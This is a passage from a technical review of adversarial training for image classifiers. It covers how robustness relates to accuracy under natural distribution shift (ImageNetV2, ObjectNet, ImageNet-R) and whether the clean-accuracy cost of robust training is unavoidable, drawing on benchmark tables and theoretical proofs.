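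Across 219 models, a straight line relating accuracy on the original test set to accuracy on ImageNetV2 fitted closely (R² = 0.996). The fit was also close for satellite images from later years (R² = 0.984, 162 models). It was looser for camera-trap photographs of animals in new locations, with an R² of 0.881 for networks pretrained on ImageNet and 0.536 for networks trained from scratch. Changing a model's size, regularisation, training time or amount of training data only moved it along the line.

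Under some shifts, accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the shifted data don't follow a useful line. In a task of spotting tumours in tissue samples from an unfamiliar hospital, models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Adding Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 pictures also broke the relation. Effective robustness means little in these cases because it is measured against that line.

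Miller and colleagues left open whether robustness methods can improve on ordinary training. Their results support using the trend as a baseline, including outside ImageNet, but do not show where adversarially trained models would fall relative to it on satellite or wildlife images.

### The reported trade-off in ARES-Bench

*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) provides the most useful later data on ImageNet. Its benchmark, ARES-Bench, covers 55 ImageNet models: 24 standard models, nine pretrained on ImageNet-21K (14 million images in 21,000 classes), three with self-supervised pretraining, which needs no labels, and 19 with adversarial training. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained twelve of the 19, using an l∞ budget of 4/255 and three PGD steps. The other seven came from earlier releases, several of them through *RobustBench*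 (2020), a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a strong combination of attacks.

These 19 networks include much newer designs than those in the 2020 testbed. Vision transformers (ViTs) cut a picture into patches and exchange information between all the patches. Swin and XCiT are later transformer designs, and ConvNeXt is a convolutional network from 2022 that uses some of the transformers' features. The largest networks, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, each have nearly 190 million parameters, about eight times as many as a ResNet-50.

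Liu and colleagues conclude that adversarial robustness trades off against natural robustness within a given architecture. Except for the plain ViTs, almost all of their adversarially trained models do worse on the natural measure than their standard counterparts. Adversarial training lowers accuracy by 7 to 14 points on ImageNetV2 and by 7 to 12 points on ObjectNet in nine ResNets, ConvNeXts and Swins. These are the models of those three types that the team trained itself and for which it also lists a standard version trained only on ImageNet. Relative robustness (τ) is therefore strongly negative, as it was in the testbed.

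Clean accuracy fell too, so these losses alone don't show that adversarial training makes a network more sensitive to shift. The summary "natural robustness" score makes this problem worse because the ten columns it averages include accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet validation set, on the same photographs with corrected labels, and on ImageNetV2. A drop in clean accuracy alone will therefore lower the score.

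The average is also misleading for the ViTs. Adversarial training raises the average score of ViT-B, the mid-sized version, from 35.8 to 39.1 because of gains of 11 to 18 points on stylised images, sketches and renditions. Its accuracy falls by 1.2 points on ImageNetV2, 0.5 on ObjectNet and 2.5 on ImageNet-A. The standard ViT-B is an unusually weak baseline, with only 75.8% clean accuracy, against 84.6% when pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Liu and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples act as data augmentation for ViTs, which need more data than convolutional networks because they have fewer built-in assumptions about images.

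### Comparing the newer models at equal clean accuracy

Liu and colleagues' tables list clean and shifted accuracy for every model, so it is possible to calculate effective robustness from them. The figures below are such a calculation, and the authors do not report them. The method follows Taori and colleagues: take the logits of both accuracies and fit a straight line to the 24 standard models only. The results are

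$$\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{V2}}) = 0.92 \cdot \mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{clean}}) - 0.50$$

$$\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ObjectNet}}) = 1.31 \cdot \mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{clean}}) - 3.19$$

with R² values of 0.98 and 0.91. For the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B, clean accuracy is 77.1%, a logit of 1.21. The first line then predicts a logit of about 0.61, or 64.9% on ImageNetV2. The network's actual accuracy is 64.9%.

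The table gives the same comparison for nine of the 19 adversarially trained networks. Accuracy under attack was measured with AutoAttack at 4/255 on 1,000 unshifted photographs.

| Adversarially trained network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | ImageNetV2 | ρ on ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ρ on ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (Engstrom and colleagues) | 62.9% | 30.9% | 50.2% | +0.6 | 8.0% | +0.4 |
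| ResNet-50 | 66.1% | 34.1% | 53.0% | +0.2 | 9.1% | +0.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 72.4% | 46.7% | 60.0% | +0.5 | 13.0% | +0.3 |
| ViT-B | 73.4% | 49.7% | 60.4% | −0.2 | 12.7% | −0.8 |
| XCiT-L | 75.1% | 49.6% | 62.7% | +0.1 | 13.4% | −1.5 |
| Swin-B | 76.8% | 57.3% | 64.5% | 0.0 | 15.5% | −1.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 77.1% | 56.8% | 64.9% | 0.0 | 16.5% | −0.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.1% | 60.1% | 66.2% | +0.1 | 17.7% | −0.2 |
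| Swin-L | 78.7% | 62.3% | 66.9% | +0.1 | 18.2% | −0.3 |

Eighteen of the 19 networks lie within 0.6 points of the ImageNetV2 trend, which is less than the sampling error of a 10,000-photograph test set. The first row also provides a check on the method, because it appears to be the 4/255 network for which Taori and colleagues reported a ρ of +0.53. The calculation here gives +0.6.

The exception is Xie and colleagues' ResNet-152 with denoising blocks, at −3.1. Taori and colleagues report +0.38 for what seems to be the same network. The low value may therefore come from differences in how the two groups evaluated the network, so it is poor evidence that adversarial training does harm.

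Fourteen of Liu and colleagues' 19 models have clean accuracies between 70% and 79%, where there are many standard models to compare them with, and they are also on the trend line. This removes one of the doubts about the 2020 result, which relied on extrapolating the line to low accuracies.

Accuracy under attack doubles from the first row to the last, but ρ on ImageNetV2 does not rise. The Swin-L network is nearly 17 points more accurate on ImageNetV2 than the early ResNet-50s, but its higher clean accuracy accounts for all of the difference. This suggests that lp robustness itself does not help with new photographs.

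The ObjectNet values are less certain because standard models scatter more widely around that line. The three standard ResNets are about two points above it, and the three standard ViTs are one to four points below. The result depends on the choice of baseline, as a comparison of individual networks with the same clean accuracy shows. Each cell gives the adversarially trained network's accuracy first and the standard network's second.

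| Adversarially trained (clean accuracy) | Standard (clean accuracy) | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L (78.1%) | ResNet-152 (78.2%) | 66.2 / 66.9 | 17.7 / 20.0 | 14.1 / 6.4 | 59.4 / 40.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B (77.1%) | ResNet-101 (77.3%) | 64.9 / 65.7 | 16.5 / 19.1 | 12.2 / 5.1 | 56.8 / 38.7 |
| Swin-S (75.8%) | ResNet-50 (75.9%) | 63.3 / 63.3 | 15.3 / 17.9 | 10.6 / 0.1 | 52.5 / 35.4 |
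| Swin-S (75.8%) | ViT-B (75.8%) | 63.3 / 61.6 | 15.3 / 13.2 | 10.6 / 11.4 | 52.5 / 32.8 |
| ResNet-152 (72.4%) | VGG19 (72.2%) | 60.0 / 59.7 | 13.0 / 13.4 | 5.4 / 2.4 | 47.2 / 27.6 |

On ObjectNet, the newer adversarially trained networks are two to three points worse than standard ResNets, but one of them, Swin-S, is two points better than a standard ViT. Sampling error is too small to explain these gaps. It is about 0.6 points either way for each model, even if only the third or so of ObjectNet's photographs that show ImageNet classes are scored. The difference comes from architecture and training recipe, and it is as large as any effect of adversarial training that we could hope to detect with these pairs. The safest reading is that adversarial training gives no visible benefit on ObjectNet, and perhaps a small loss.

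Within one architecture, adversarial training lowers ImageNet-A accuracy sharply, from 36.6% to 12.2% for ConvNeXt-B. The adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B still beats a standard ResNet-101, which scores 5.1%, but the ResNet-50 filter used to build ImageNet-A makes the set especially hard for ResNets and their relatives. A network with a different design makes different mistakes and gets some of these pictures right without being more robust in general. The standard ViT-B, for example, scores 11.4%, slightly more than the adversarially trained Swin-S. The standard ResNet-50's 0.1% is probably an extreme case of the same effect, if its weights are the ones used for the filtering.

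ImageNet-R is an exception that has not weakened with the newer models. The adversarially trained networks beat every standard network of equal clean accuracy in the table by 17 to 20 points, and most also beat the standard version of their own architecture.

### Accuracy under attack on shifted data

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, asked instead how well adversarial robustness itself survives a shift. They evaluated 706 robust models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 187 from published work and the rest trained by the team. The natural shifts are four new test sets for each dataset, which for ImageNet are ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. The synthetic shifts are fifteen types of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, each at five severities. For every shift, they measured each model's clean accuracy and its accuracy under the type of attack used in its training.

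On these shifted test sets, robustness to attack drops by an average of 18 percentage points for CIFAR-10 models trained at an l∞ budget of 8/255, and 27 points for ImageNet models trained at 4/255. The models that are most robust on the original test set also lose the most robustness. A model with high lp robustness on ImageNet photographs is therefore still fairly easy to attack on photographs from other sources.

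The CIFAR-10 figures below show how far the two quantities can diverge. The shifted scores weight the natural test sets and the corruptions equally, so they do not measure natural shift alone.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy under shift | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy under attack on shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDM, the top model under attack | 93.2% | 76.0% | 70.7% | 44.4% |
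| ResNet-18 with PGD training | 83.4% | 64.6% | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| PreActResNet-18 with fast single-step training | 83.3% | 64.9% | 43.3% | 25.3% |
| CARD-Deck, a method for image corruptions | 96.5% | 83.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

The two small ResNets have practically the same clean accuracy. The one trained with PGD is six points more accurate under attack than the one trained with a single-step method, and five points more accurate under attack on shifted data, but 0.3 points less accurate on shifted data without an attack. CARD-Deck has the highest accuracy on shifted images that haven't been attacked, but almost zero accuracy under attack. A classifier's accuracy under attack is therefore of little use in predicting how well it will handle new photographs.

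Li and colleagues found the same thing across their whole collection by fitting lines between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on shifted data. Clean accuracy on the original data predicts clean accuracy on shifted data, and accuracy under attack on the original data predicts accuracy under attack on shifted data, with R² above 0.9 for most shifts. Using either kind of accuracy on the original data to predict the other kind on shifted data shows no evident relation on CIFAR-10 and only a weak one on ImageNet. This fits the low correlations that Taori and colleagues found between robustness to attacks and robustness to new photographs.

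Their most surprising result is that, under most corruptions, adversarially trained models follow the linear trend between clean and shifted accuracy more tightly than standard models do. On CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian or shot noise, R² is around 0.8 for adversarially trained models, while standard models show almost no linear relation. Li and colleagues' explanation is that corruption damages standard models by very different amounts, while adversarial training limits the damage and so reduces the differences between models. They took the figures for standard models from Miller and colleagues, who had transformed the accuracies to make the relation straighter, but used untransformed accuracies for their own adversarially trained models. This difference would tend to work against their finding, so the finding probably isn't an artefact of the scale. However, the two collections contain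 different models, and R² depends on how widely the models' accuracies are spread.

A tighter trend helps in choosing between adversarially trained models, since the one with the best clean accuracy will usually also do best on the corrupted images. It does not show that their line is higher than the one for standard models. A group of networks could follow its own line exactly and still all do worse on those images than standard networks of equal clean accuracy.

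The benchmark also has its own version of effective robustness, measured against a line fitted to "a group of models", apparently the robust ones in the collection. By this measure, the PGD-trained ResNet-18 in the table scores −1.1 for clean accuracy and +0.2 for accuracy under attack. These values are relative to other robust models, so they can't be compared directly with the ρ values from the ImageNet testbed, where the baseline is standard training.

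Finally, Li and colleagues extended their lines to 100% accuracy under attack on the original test set, to predict how high accuracy under attack could go on shifted data. On ImageNet the predicted ceiling is 43%. For fog the slope is only about 0.1, so ten more points of robustness on ordinary photographs would bring one more point on foggy ones. Extrapolating that far beyond any existing model is speculative, but the slopes show that gains on the usual attack benchmarks carry over poorly to shifted data, even when accuracy there is also measured under attack.

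### Better training recipes and pretrained starting points

Adversarially trained networks have improved a great deal since 2020 through better training recipes as well as larger sizes. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) started with a ConvNeXt-T, a network about as large as a ResNet-50, and added improvements one at a time. With random initial weights and simple cropping, it reached 64.0% clean accuracy and 37.1% under AutoAttack at 4/255. Starting from a network already trained in the standard way raised these to 69.4% and 41.6%. Heavy data augmentation and six times as many training epochs raised them to 72.4% and 48.6%.

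Singh and colleagues trained their networks against l∞ perturbations only, then tested generalisation to l1 and l2 attacks. Their main results include no tests on new photographs. However, by the line calculated from Liu and colleagues' tables, a rise in clean accuracy from 64.0% to 72.4% should raise ImageNetV2 accuracy from about 51% to about 60%. If so, a better training recipe would help substantially with new photographs, because the network classifies all photographs better.

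A modification by Singh and colleagues would make a good test of whether lp robustness matters under natural shift. ConvNeXt normally begins by cutting the picture into separate patches of 4 by 4 pixels. They replaced this first layer with a ConvStem, which consists of two small overlapping convolutions. In the ConvNeXt-T with the full recipe, this raised accuracy under two unfamiliar attacks, from 38.0% to 48.4% for l2 and from 14.9% to 24.5% for l1, while clean accuracy hardly changed (72.4% and 72.7%). Because the two networks have similar clean accuracy, the trend predicts nearly identical scores on ImageNetV2. A clear difference between them would be evidence that broader lp robustness has some value under natural shift.

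Their largest convolutional model, a ConvNeXt-B with a ConvStem, has 75.9% clean accuracy and 56.1% accuracy under attack. The trend predicts that it would score about 63.5% on ImageNetV2, close to the 63.3% that a standard ResNet-50 scores in Liu and colleagues' tables. The standard ConvNeXt-B scores 73.7%.

Starting from a network pretrained on far more data might also improve on the early models. Extra data was the main exception to the testbed's negative findings, and adversarial training might preserve some of that advantage. So far, the results are discouraging even without distribution shift. Liu and colleagues tried three pretrained starting points for adversarial training on ImageNet. For Swin-B, pretraining on ImageNet-21K raised clean accuracy from 76.6% to 77.5% and left accuracy under attack almost the same (57.3% and 57.4%), though training converged faster. Singh and colleagues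 also found no further benefit from ImageNet-21K over a good standard model trained on ImageNet alone. SimMIM, a self-supervised method that trains a network to fill in hidden parts of images, gave Swin-B 77.2% clean accuracy and 55.9% under attack.

The third starting point was CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. Liu and colleagues took only its image encoder, a ViT-B, and trained it adversarially on ImageNet. It reached 69.0% clean accuracy and 42.8% under attack, well below the 74.7% and 49.7% of a ViT-B adversarially trained from scratch. They believe that the encoder, once separated from the text half of the model, had to rebuild its features during training. Because this experiment used CLIP only as initial weights for an ordinary 1,000-class classifier, it provides little evidence about methods that keep the text encoder and harden CLIP as a whole, which could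 in principle preserve more of what CLIP learned from captions. The clean accuracy of the network that Liu and colleagues trained was so low that it would need a large positive ρ just to match the from-scratch network on new photographs.

More recent work on pretrained models is larger in scale but still mostly tests synthetic shifts. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 40 pretrained networks, two adversarial training losses and three ways of adapting the networks to a new task on six datasets, for a total of 1,440 configurations and 7,200 measurements. It trains every network with an l∞ budget of 4/255 and tests it on clean images, attacks in three norms, and common corruptions. Convolutional networks with supervised pretraining on large datasets often did best. Starting from an adversarially trained network helped mainly when further training was limited.

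The authors acknowledge that a gap remains between synthetic tests and the real world. They defend synthetic tests by citing a 2021 study by Laugros and colleagues, which found that synthetic robustness correlates much better with natural robustness when the tests include a broad range of perturbations. That may be true, but most of the variety in such tests comes from the corruptions, so their breadth gives no particular reason to expect that training against lp attacks will help.

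## How much clean accuracy does adversarial training cost, and is the cost unavoidable?

At the perturbation budgets common on ImageNet, adversarial training lowers a ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 12 to 28 percentage points. Larger networks and better training recipes have reduced the loss but not eliminated it. The median loss was about 8 points in a 2026 survey of 30 robust ImageNet models. Researchers disagree about whether the loss can be avoided entirely. One theoretical argument implies that some loss is unavoidable, while another attributes it to limited training data and imperfect methods.

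### What the loss means for new photographs

Adversarially trained networks lie on the ImageNetV2 accuracy trend, so their clean accuracy largely determines their accuracy on its new photographs. The table shows the results of applying the ImageNetV2 line, calculated earlier from Liu and colleagues' standard models, to four ResNet-50s from the testbed of Taori and colleagues.

| ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Trend predicts on ImageNetV2 | Predicted loss on ImageNetV2 |
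|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 76.13% | 63.8% | n/a |
| l∞ budget 4/255 | 62.42% | 49.2% | 14.6 |
| l2 budget 3 | 57.90% | 44.8% | 19.0 |
| l∞ budget 8/255 | 47.91% | 36.0% | 27.8 |

Each point of clean accuracy lost lowers ImageNetV2 accuracy by roughly one point. To match the standard network on ImageNetV2, the 4/255 network would need a ρ of about +14.6, seven times the testbed's maximum of +2.09. Even with that maximum, a ResNet-50 could lose only about 1.8 points of clean accuracy before it did worse on ImageNetV2 than the standard network.

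### The cost at each epsilon

In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained the same architectures at many values of epsilon and released all the models. They trained every network from scratch for 90 epochs, using a three-step attack for the robust ones. The table gives clean accuracy at some of the l2 budgets, to show how small epsilon would have to be to keep the drop in clean accuracy under 1.8 points. The two wide networks are ResNet-50s with layers two and four times as wide.

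| l2 budget | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Wide ResNet-50 (x2) | Wide ResNet-50 (x4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 69.79% | 75.80% | 76.97% | 77.91% |
| 0.1 | 68.77% | 74.78% | 76.74% | 77.64% |
| 0.25 | 67.43% | 74.14% | 76.21% | 77.10% |
| 0.5 | 65.49% | 73.16% | 75.11% | 76.52% |
| 1 | 62.32% | 70.43% | 73.41% | 75.51% |
| 3 | 53.12% | 62.83% | 66.90% | 69.67% |
| 5 | 45.59% | 56.13% | 60.94% | 65.20% |

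The ResNet-50 passes the 1.8-point mark between budgets of 0.25 and 0.5, about a tenth of the usual l2 budget of 3. For l∞ budgets it passes the mark even sooner. At 0.5/255, where the attacker can change each colour value by only half a step, the network has already lost 2.1 points. Its clean accuracy then falls to 72.05% at 1/255, 69.10% at 2/255, 63.86% at 4/255 and 54.53% at 8/255. (At budgets below 0.1 the loss nearly vanishes, and some networks even gain slightly, which matters for weak adversarial training.)

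Bigger networks lose less clean accuracy. At an l2 budget of 3, the ResNet-18 loses 16.7 points, the ResNet-50 loses 13.0 and the widest network loses 8.2. Among the other designs that Salman and colleagues trained at this budget, DenseNet-161, a large network, loses 11 points, and ShuffleNet, a small one built for phones, loses 21. This is plausibly because fitting every point in a ball around each photograph takes more capacity than fitting the photograph alone, and small networks have less to spare.

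Clean accuracy also depends on the training recipe. At an epsilon of 8/255, Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy 6.6 points higher than the one in Taori and colleagues' testbed, and at an l2 budget of 3 the difference is 4.9 points. Any single figure for the accuracy lost at a given epsilon is therefore approximate.

### A toy problem in which the cost is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when training examples were scarce, most clearly on MNIST. It can act as data augmentation, because each perturbed image still shows the same object. As the researchers added examples, the benefit shrank and then turned into a loss. On all of CIFAR-10, a standard network reached 92.2% clean accuracy, and one trained at an l∞ budget of 8/255 reached 79.6%. Training on an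 equal mix of clean and perturbed images recovered 5.2 of the lost points but lowered accuracy under attack by 4.4 points.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, attacked 18 ImageNet models and found that the more accurate ones were generally less robust, which suggested that standard networks have a trade-off too. That pattern doesn't hold among adversarially trained networks. Liu and colleagues' most accurate models are also their most robust.

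To explain the loss, Tsipras and colleagues constructed an artificial classification problem in which nobody can avoid it. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the strong feature alone gives the right label 95% of the time. Each weak feature is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean shifted towards the label by only 0.03, so guessing from one of them is right about 51% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 cancels most of the noise. The average has a standard deviation of 0.01, and its mean is 0.03 on the correct side of zero, or three standard deviations, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time.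 The best strategy on clean data is therefore to rely on the weak features.

Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06. This is far too little to flip the strong feature, which is +1 or −1, but it is enough to shift the mean of every weak feature from 0.03 in the label's direction to 0.03 in the opposite direction. The weak features then have the same distribution as they would for the opposite label, so the averaging classifier's accuracy is only about 0.1%.

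A cleverer classifier can't escape this. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against an l∞ attacker with ε ≥ 2η. The proof needs only two quantities. Let A be the probability that the classifier answers against both kinds of feature when they point to the same label. Let B be the probability that it sides with the strong feature when the strong and weak features point to opposite labels.

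On clean data the weak features always come from the distribution of the true label. With probability p the strong feature agrees with them, and the classifier is wrong if it goes against both. With probability 1 − p the strong feature is misleading, and the classifier is wrong if it sides with it. The clean error is therefore

$$pA + (1-p)B \le \delta$$

Under the attack, the weak features point to the wrong label. With probability p the strong feature is still right, and the classifier succeeds only if it sides with it. With probability 1 − p everything points the wrong way, and the classifier succeeds only by going against all of it. Its accuracy under this attack is pB + (1−p)A, and since p is at least one half,

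$$pB + (1-p)A \;\le\; pB + \frac{p^2}{1-p}A \;=\; \frac{p}{1-p}\big(pA + (1-p)B\big) \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1−p) is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has δ = 0.01, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of cases, and a classifier with only 1% error must get at least four fifths of those cases right by following the weak features. In the other 95% of cases, the attacker can create the same conflict between the features. The classifier can't distinguish the two situations, so it follows the strong feature in at most a fifth of the attacked cases, and a fifth of 95% is 19%.

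At 96% clean accuracy, the bound on robust accuracy is 76%, and at 95% it is 95%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature achieves 95% on both, so the bound is tight at that point. Tsipras and colleagues also show that, for a common type of linear classifier and slightly more informative weak features, standard training gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives 95% on both. The adversarially trained classifier loses about four points of clean accuracy because it ignores the weak features.

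More training data would not help here, because the theorem covers every possible classifier, including the best one possible with complete knowledge of the distribution. Whether the theorem applies to photographs depends on whether they contain features like the weak ones.

### Useful features that an attacker can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples arise from non-robust features. These are patterns in the data that predict the label very well, but people can't make sense of them and a small perturbation can disrupt them. The paper reports that such features are widespread in standard datasets.

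In the toy problem, one measure of how useful a feature is for predicting y is the average of y times the feature. For the strong feature, this average is 0.9 on clean data, and a worst-case change of 0.06 lowers it to 0.84. For a weak feature, the same change lowers it from 0.03 to −0.03. Both features are useful on clean data, but only the strong one stays useful under attack.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a discussion of these findings, concludes that such patterns are reliably present in new, real data. Relying on them is therefore not just overfitting to the training set, and a network that stops using them may lose accuracy on test images. This would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since both would have learned the same patterns. People may miss them because our eyesight is too coarse, or because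 we can't take in fine patterns spread across a whole image.

On this account, a network that gives up non-robust features loses useful information about ordinary photographs, so its clean accuracy falls. Tsipras and colleagues add that people sometimes score lower than networks on image benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore. The argument explains why adversarial training as practised lowers clean accuracy, but it does not show that the robust features in a photograph are insufficient to classify it correctly. People can evidently recognise a teapot without the brittle patterns, and a future network might too.

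### The case that the cost is avoidable

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the l∞ distance from each image to the nearest image of another class. This distance matters because if two images with different labels were closer together than twice the attack budget, an attacker could move both to the same point, and no classifier could be right about both.

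| Dataset | Twice the attack budget (2ε) | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.200 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The figures leave out a handful of duplicates and very noisy images. On CIFAR-10, any two training images with different labels differ by at least 54 of the 255 brightness steps in some colour value, and the attacker can change each value by eight. Restricted ImageNet covers only some of ImageNet's classes, and its attack budget of 0.005 is about a third of the usual 4/255. But the gap of 0.180 between its classes is more than five times as large as twice the usual budget, so the classes would stay separated at that budget too.

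Yang and colleagues then prove that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are at least 2r apart and the attacker can move an image by at most r. The classifier gives each input the label of the nearest possible image. An attacked image is still within r of its own class and at least r from every other class, so its label doesn't change. They conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not inherent in the task.

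The argument's weak point is that the proof requires the distance to every image that could belong to a class, while the measurements cover only collected images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but still expect high accuracy and robustness on the test sets, because images close to another class seem too rare to appear there.

The toy problem shows why that inference is risky. Suppose we draw 50,000 points from it, using the same numbers as above. Any two points have 10,000 pairs of random values to compare, and with that many, some pair will be far apart by chance. A quick calculation shows that points with opposite labels will practically always differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, while the attack budget is 0.06. The sample would therefore pass Yang and colleagues' test, yet on new points, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. Their measurements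 do rule out the simplest reason for a trade-off, which is that the attack budget is big enough to turn one collected image into another of a different class.

Their experiments give more direct evidence against current methods. Adversarial training and two related methods, TRADES and robust self-training, had large gaps between training and test accuracy, both on clean images and under attack. TRADES penalises a network for changing its output between an image and its perturbed copy, and robust self-training adds unlabelled images. Adding dropout, a standard technique against overfitting that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, narrowed the gaps for TRADES and robust self-training on two datasets. It also improved both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, which suggests that at least part of the lost clean accuracy comes from how the networks learn.

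*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy problem in which adversarial training lowers clean accuracy when training data are limited. The ordinary data points lie along a straight line, which a standard method can fit from a few labels. A robust method must also fit the perturbed points, so it learns a staircase shape instead. The staircase is also correct, but it takes more data to learn, and the robust method makes errors where training points are missing. The gap in clean error shrinks as the training set grows, whereas in Tsipras and colleagues' problem it would remain with any amount of data.

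Robust self-training follows from this diagnosis, and it works as follows:

1. Train a standard network on the labelled images.
2. Let this network label a large collection of unlabelled images.
3. Train a new network adversarially on both sets.

In robust self-training, a standard network labels unlabelled data, and these labels pull the robust network towards the standard network's answers where labelled data are missing. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) prove that robust self-training removes the trade-off for linear regression, reaching the best possible robust error without raising the clean error above that of the standard method. On CIFAR-10, with extra images from Tiny Images, robust self-training lowered both errors compared with ordinary adversarial training, whatever the number of labelled images.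 But a network can improve on ordinary adversarial training and still have much lower clean accuracy than a network with standard training.

### How much of the gap remains

If adversarial training reduced clean accuracy only because data and capacity are limited, the loss should shrink steadily towards zero as both grow. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) is the broadest recent measurement of this loss. It compares the clean accuracy of 186 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard with that of standard models, including one of the same or a similar architecture where one exists. The comparison appeared in July 2026, but its newest models date from 2024.

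| Benchmark and attack budget | Robust models | Average clean accuracy | Average accuracy under attack | Average gap to the matched standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, l∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 |
| CIFAR-10, l∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, l∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 |

On ImageNet, the median gap in clean accuracy between a robust model and its standard counterpart is 7.7 points, and the largest is 20.5. One robust model beats its standard counterpart, by 0.4 points. The ten most robust ImageNet models average 77.9% clean accuracy, about the same as a standard ResNet-152, but most of them are much newer networks that would score higher with standard training. The gaps for older designs may also be slightly understated, because Bunzel uses the original training recipe for standard ResNets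 instead of the later, improved one.

CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, and its clean-accuracy gap is more than twice as large. Bunzel had to match many of the CIFAR models to a related architecture, however, and with exact matches only, the gaps are 14.0 points for CIFAR-100 and 7.9 for CIFAR-10. On the limited-data view, CIFAR-100 has the larger gap because it has fewer examples per class. But telling a hundred classes apart may also depend more on faint, brittle patterns, as Tsipras and colleagues' view would suggest, so the difference doesn't show which view is right.

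The average clean accuracy of new robust ImageNet models reached 77.4% in 2024. Larger networks and newer training recipes both contributed to the rise. More labelled data has helped less on ImageNet, where pretraining on ImageNet-21K added only about one point for Liu and colleagues' Swin-B. A good part of the original loss in clean accuracy was therefore avoidable, but it is not yet known whether the rest is.

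Another approach is to combine a robust classifier with a standard one. MixedNUTS does this and comes closest to standard accuracy among the CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, 4.3 points below the best standard model. A hybrid may also have the highest clean accuracy on ImageNet, 81.5%. Bunzel credits that figure to Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B with a ConvStem, but this is probably a mistake, because Singh and colleagues reported 75.9% for that network.

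In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) train one copy of the network on clean images and another on perturbed ones, each with its own settings. A third copy keeps a running average of their parameters, and from a certain point in training they regularly reset the first two copies to that average. They report that this significantly eases the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, but they don't claim to have removed it. They still describe a significant loss of clean accuracy as one of the two main limitations of adversarial training.

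The remaining gap is still large on new photographs. A standard network with 83.1% clean accuracy, the median for Bunzel's matched ImageNet models, should score about 72% on ImageNetV2 according to the trend. If adversarial training lowers its clean accuracy by the median 7.7 points, its predicted ImageNetV2 score falls to about 63%.

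## On which shifts do adversarially trained models beat the trend?

Adversarially trained networks score well above the accuracy trend on two kinds of natural shift: from a video frame to its close neighbours, and from photographs to renditions such as paintings, toys and sketches. On video frames, the gain is usually too small to make up for the accuracy these networks lose elsewhere, so a standard ResNet-50 still does at least as well. On renditions, some of the larger adversarially trained networks beat their standard counterparts. The usual explanation is that adversarial training makes a network rely less on texture and more on shape. This fits the pattern fairly well, although the standard test for shape and texture has problems.

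### Neighbouring video frames

The worst-frame score on the two video test sets resembles accuracy under an lp attack, because a single failure among the frames near an anchor counts as an error, just as a single failure inside the ball does. The video test is milder because nobody chose the frames to fool a particular network, but harsher because a slight camera movement can change many pixel values by far more than 4/255. Still, both tests reward a network whose answer stays the same when the picture changes slightly, which is what adversarial training optimises for.

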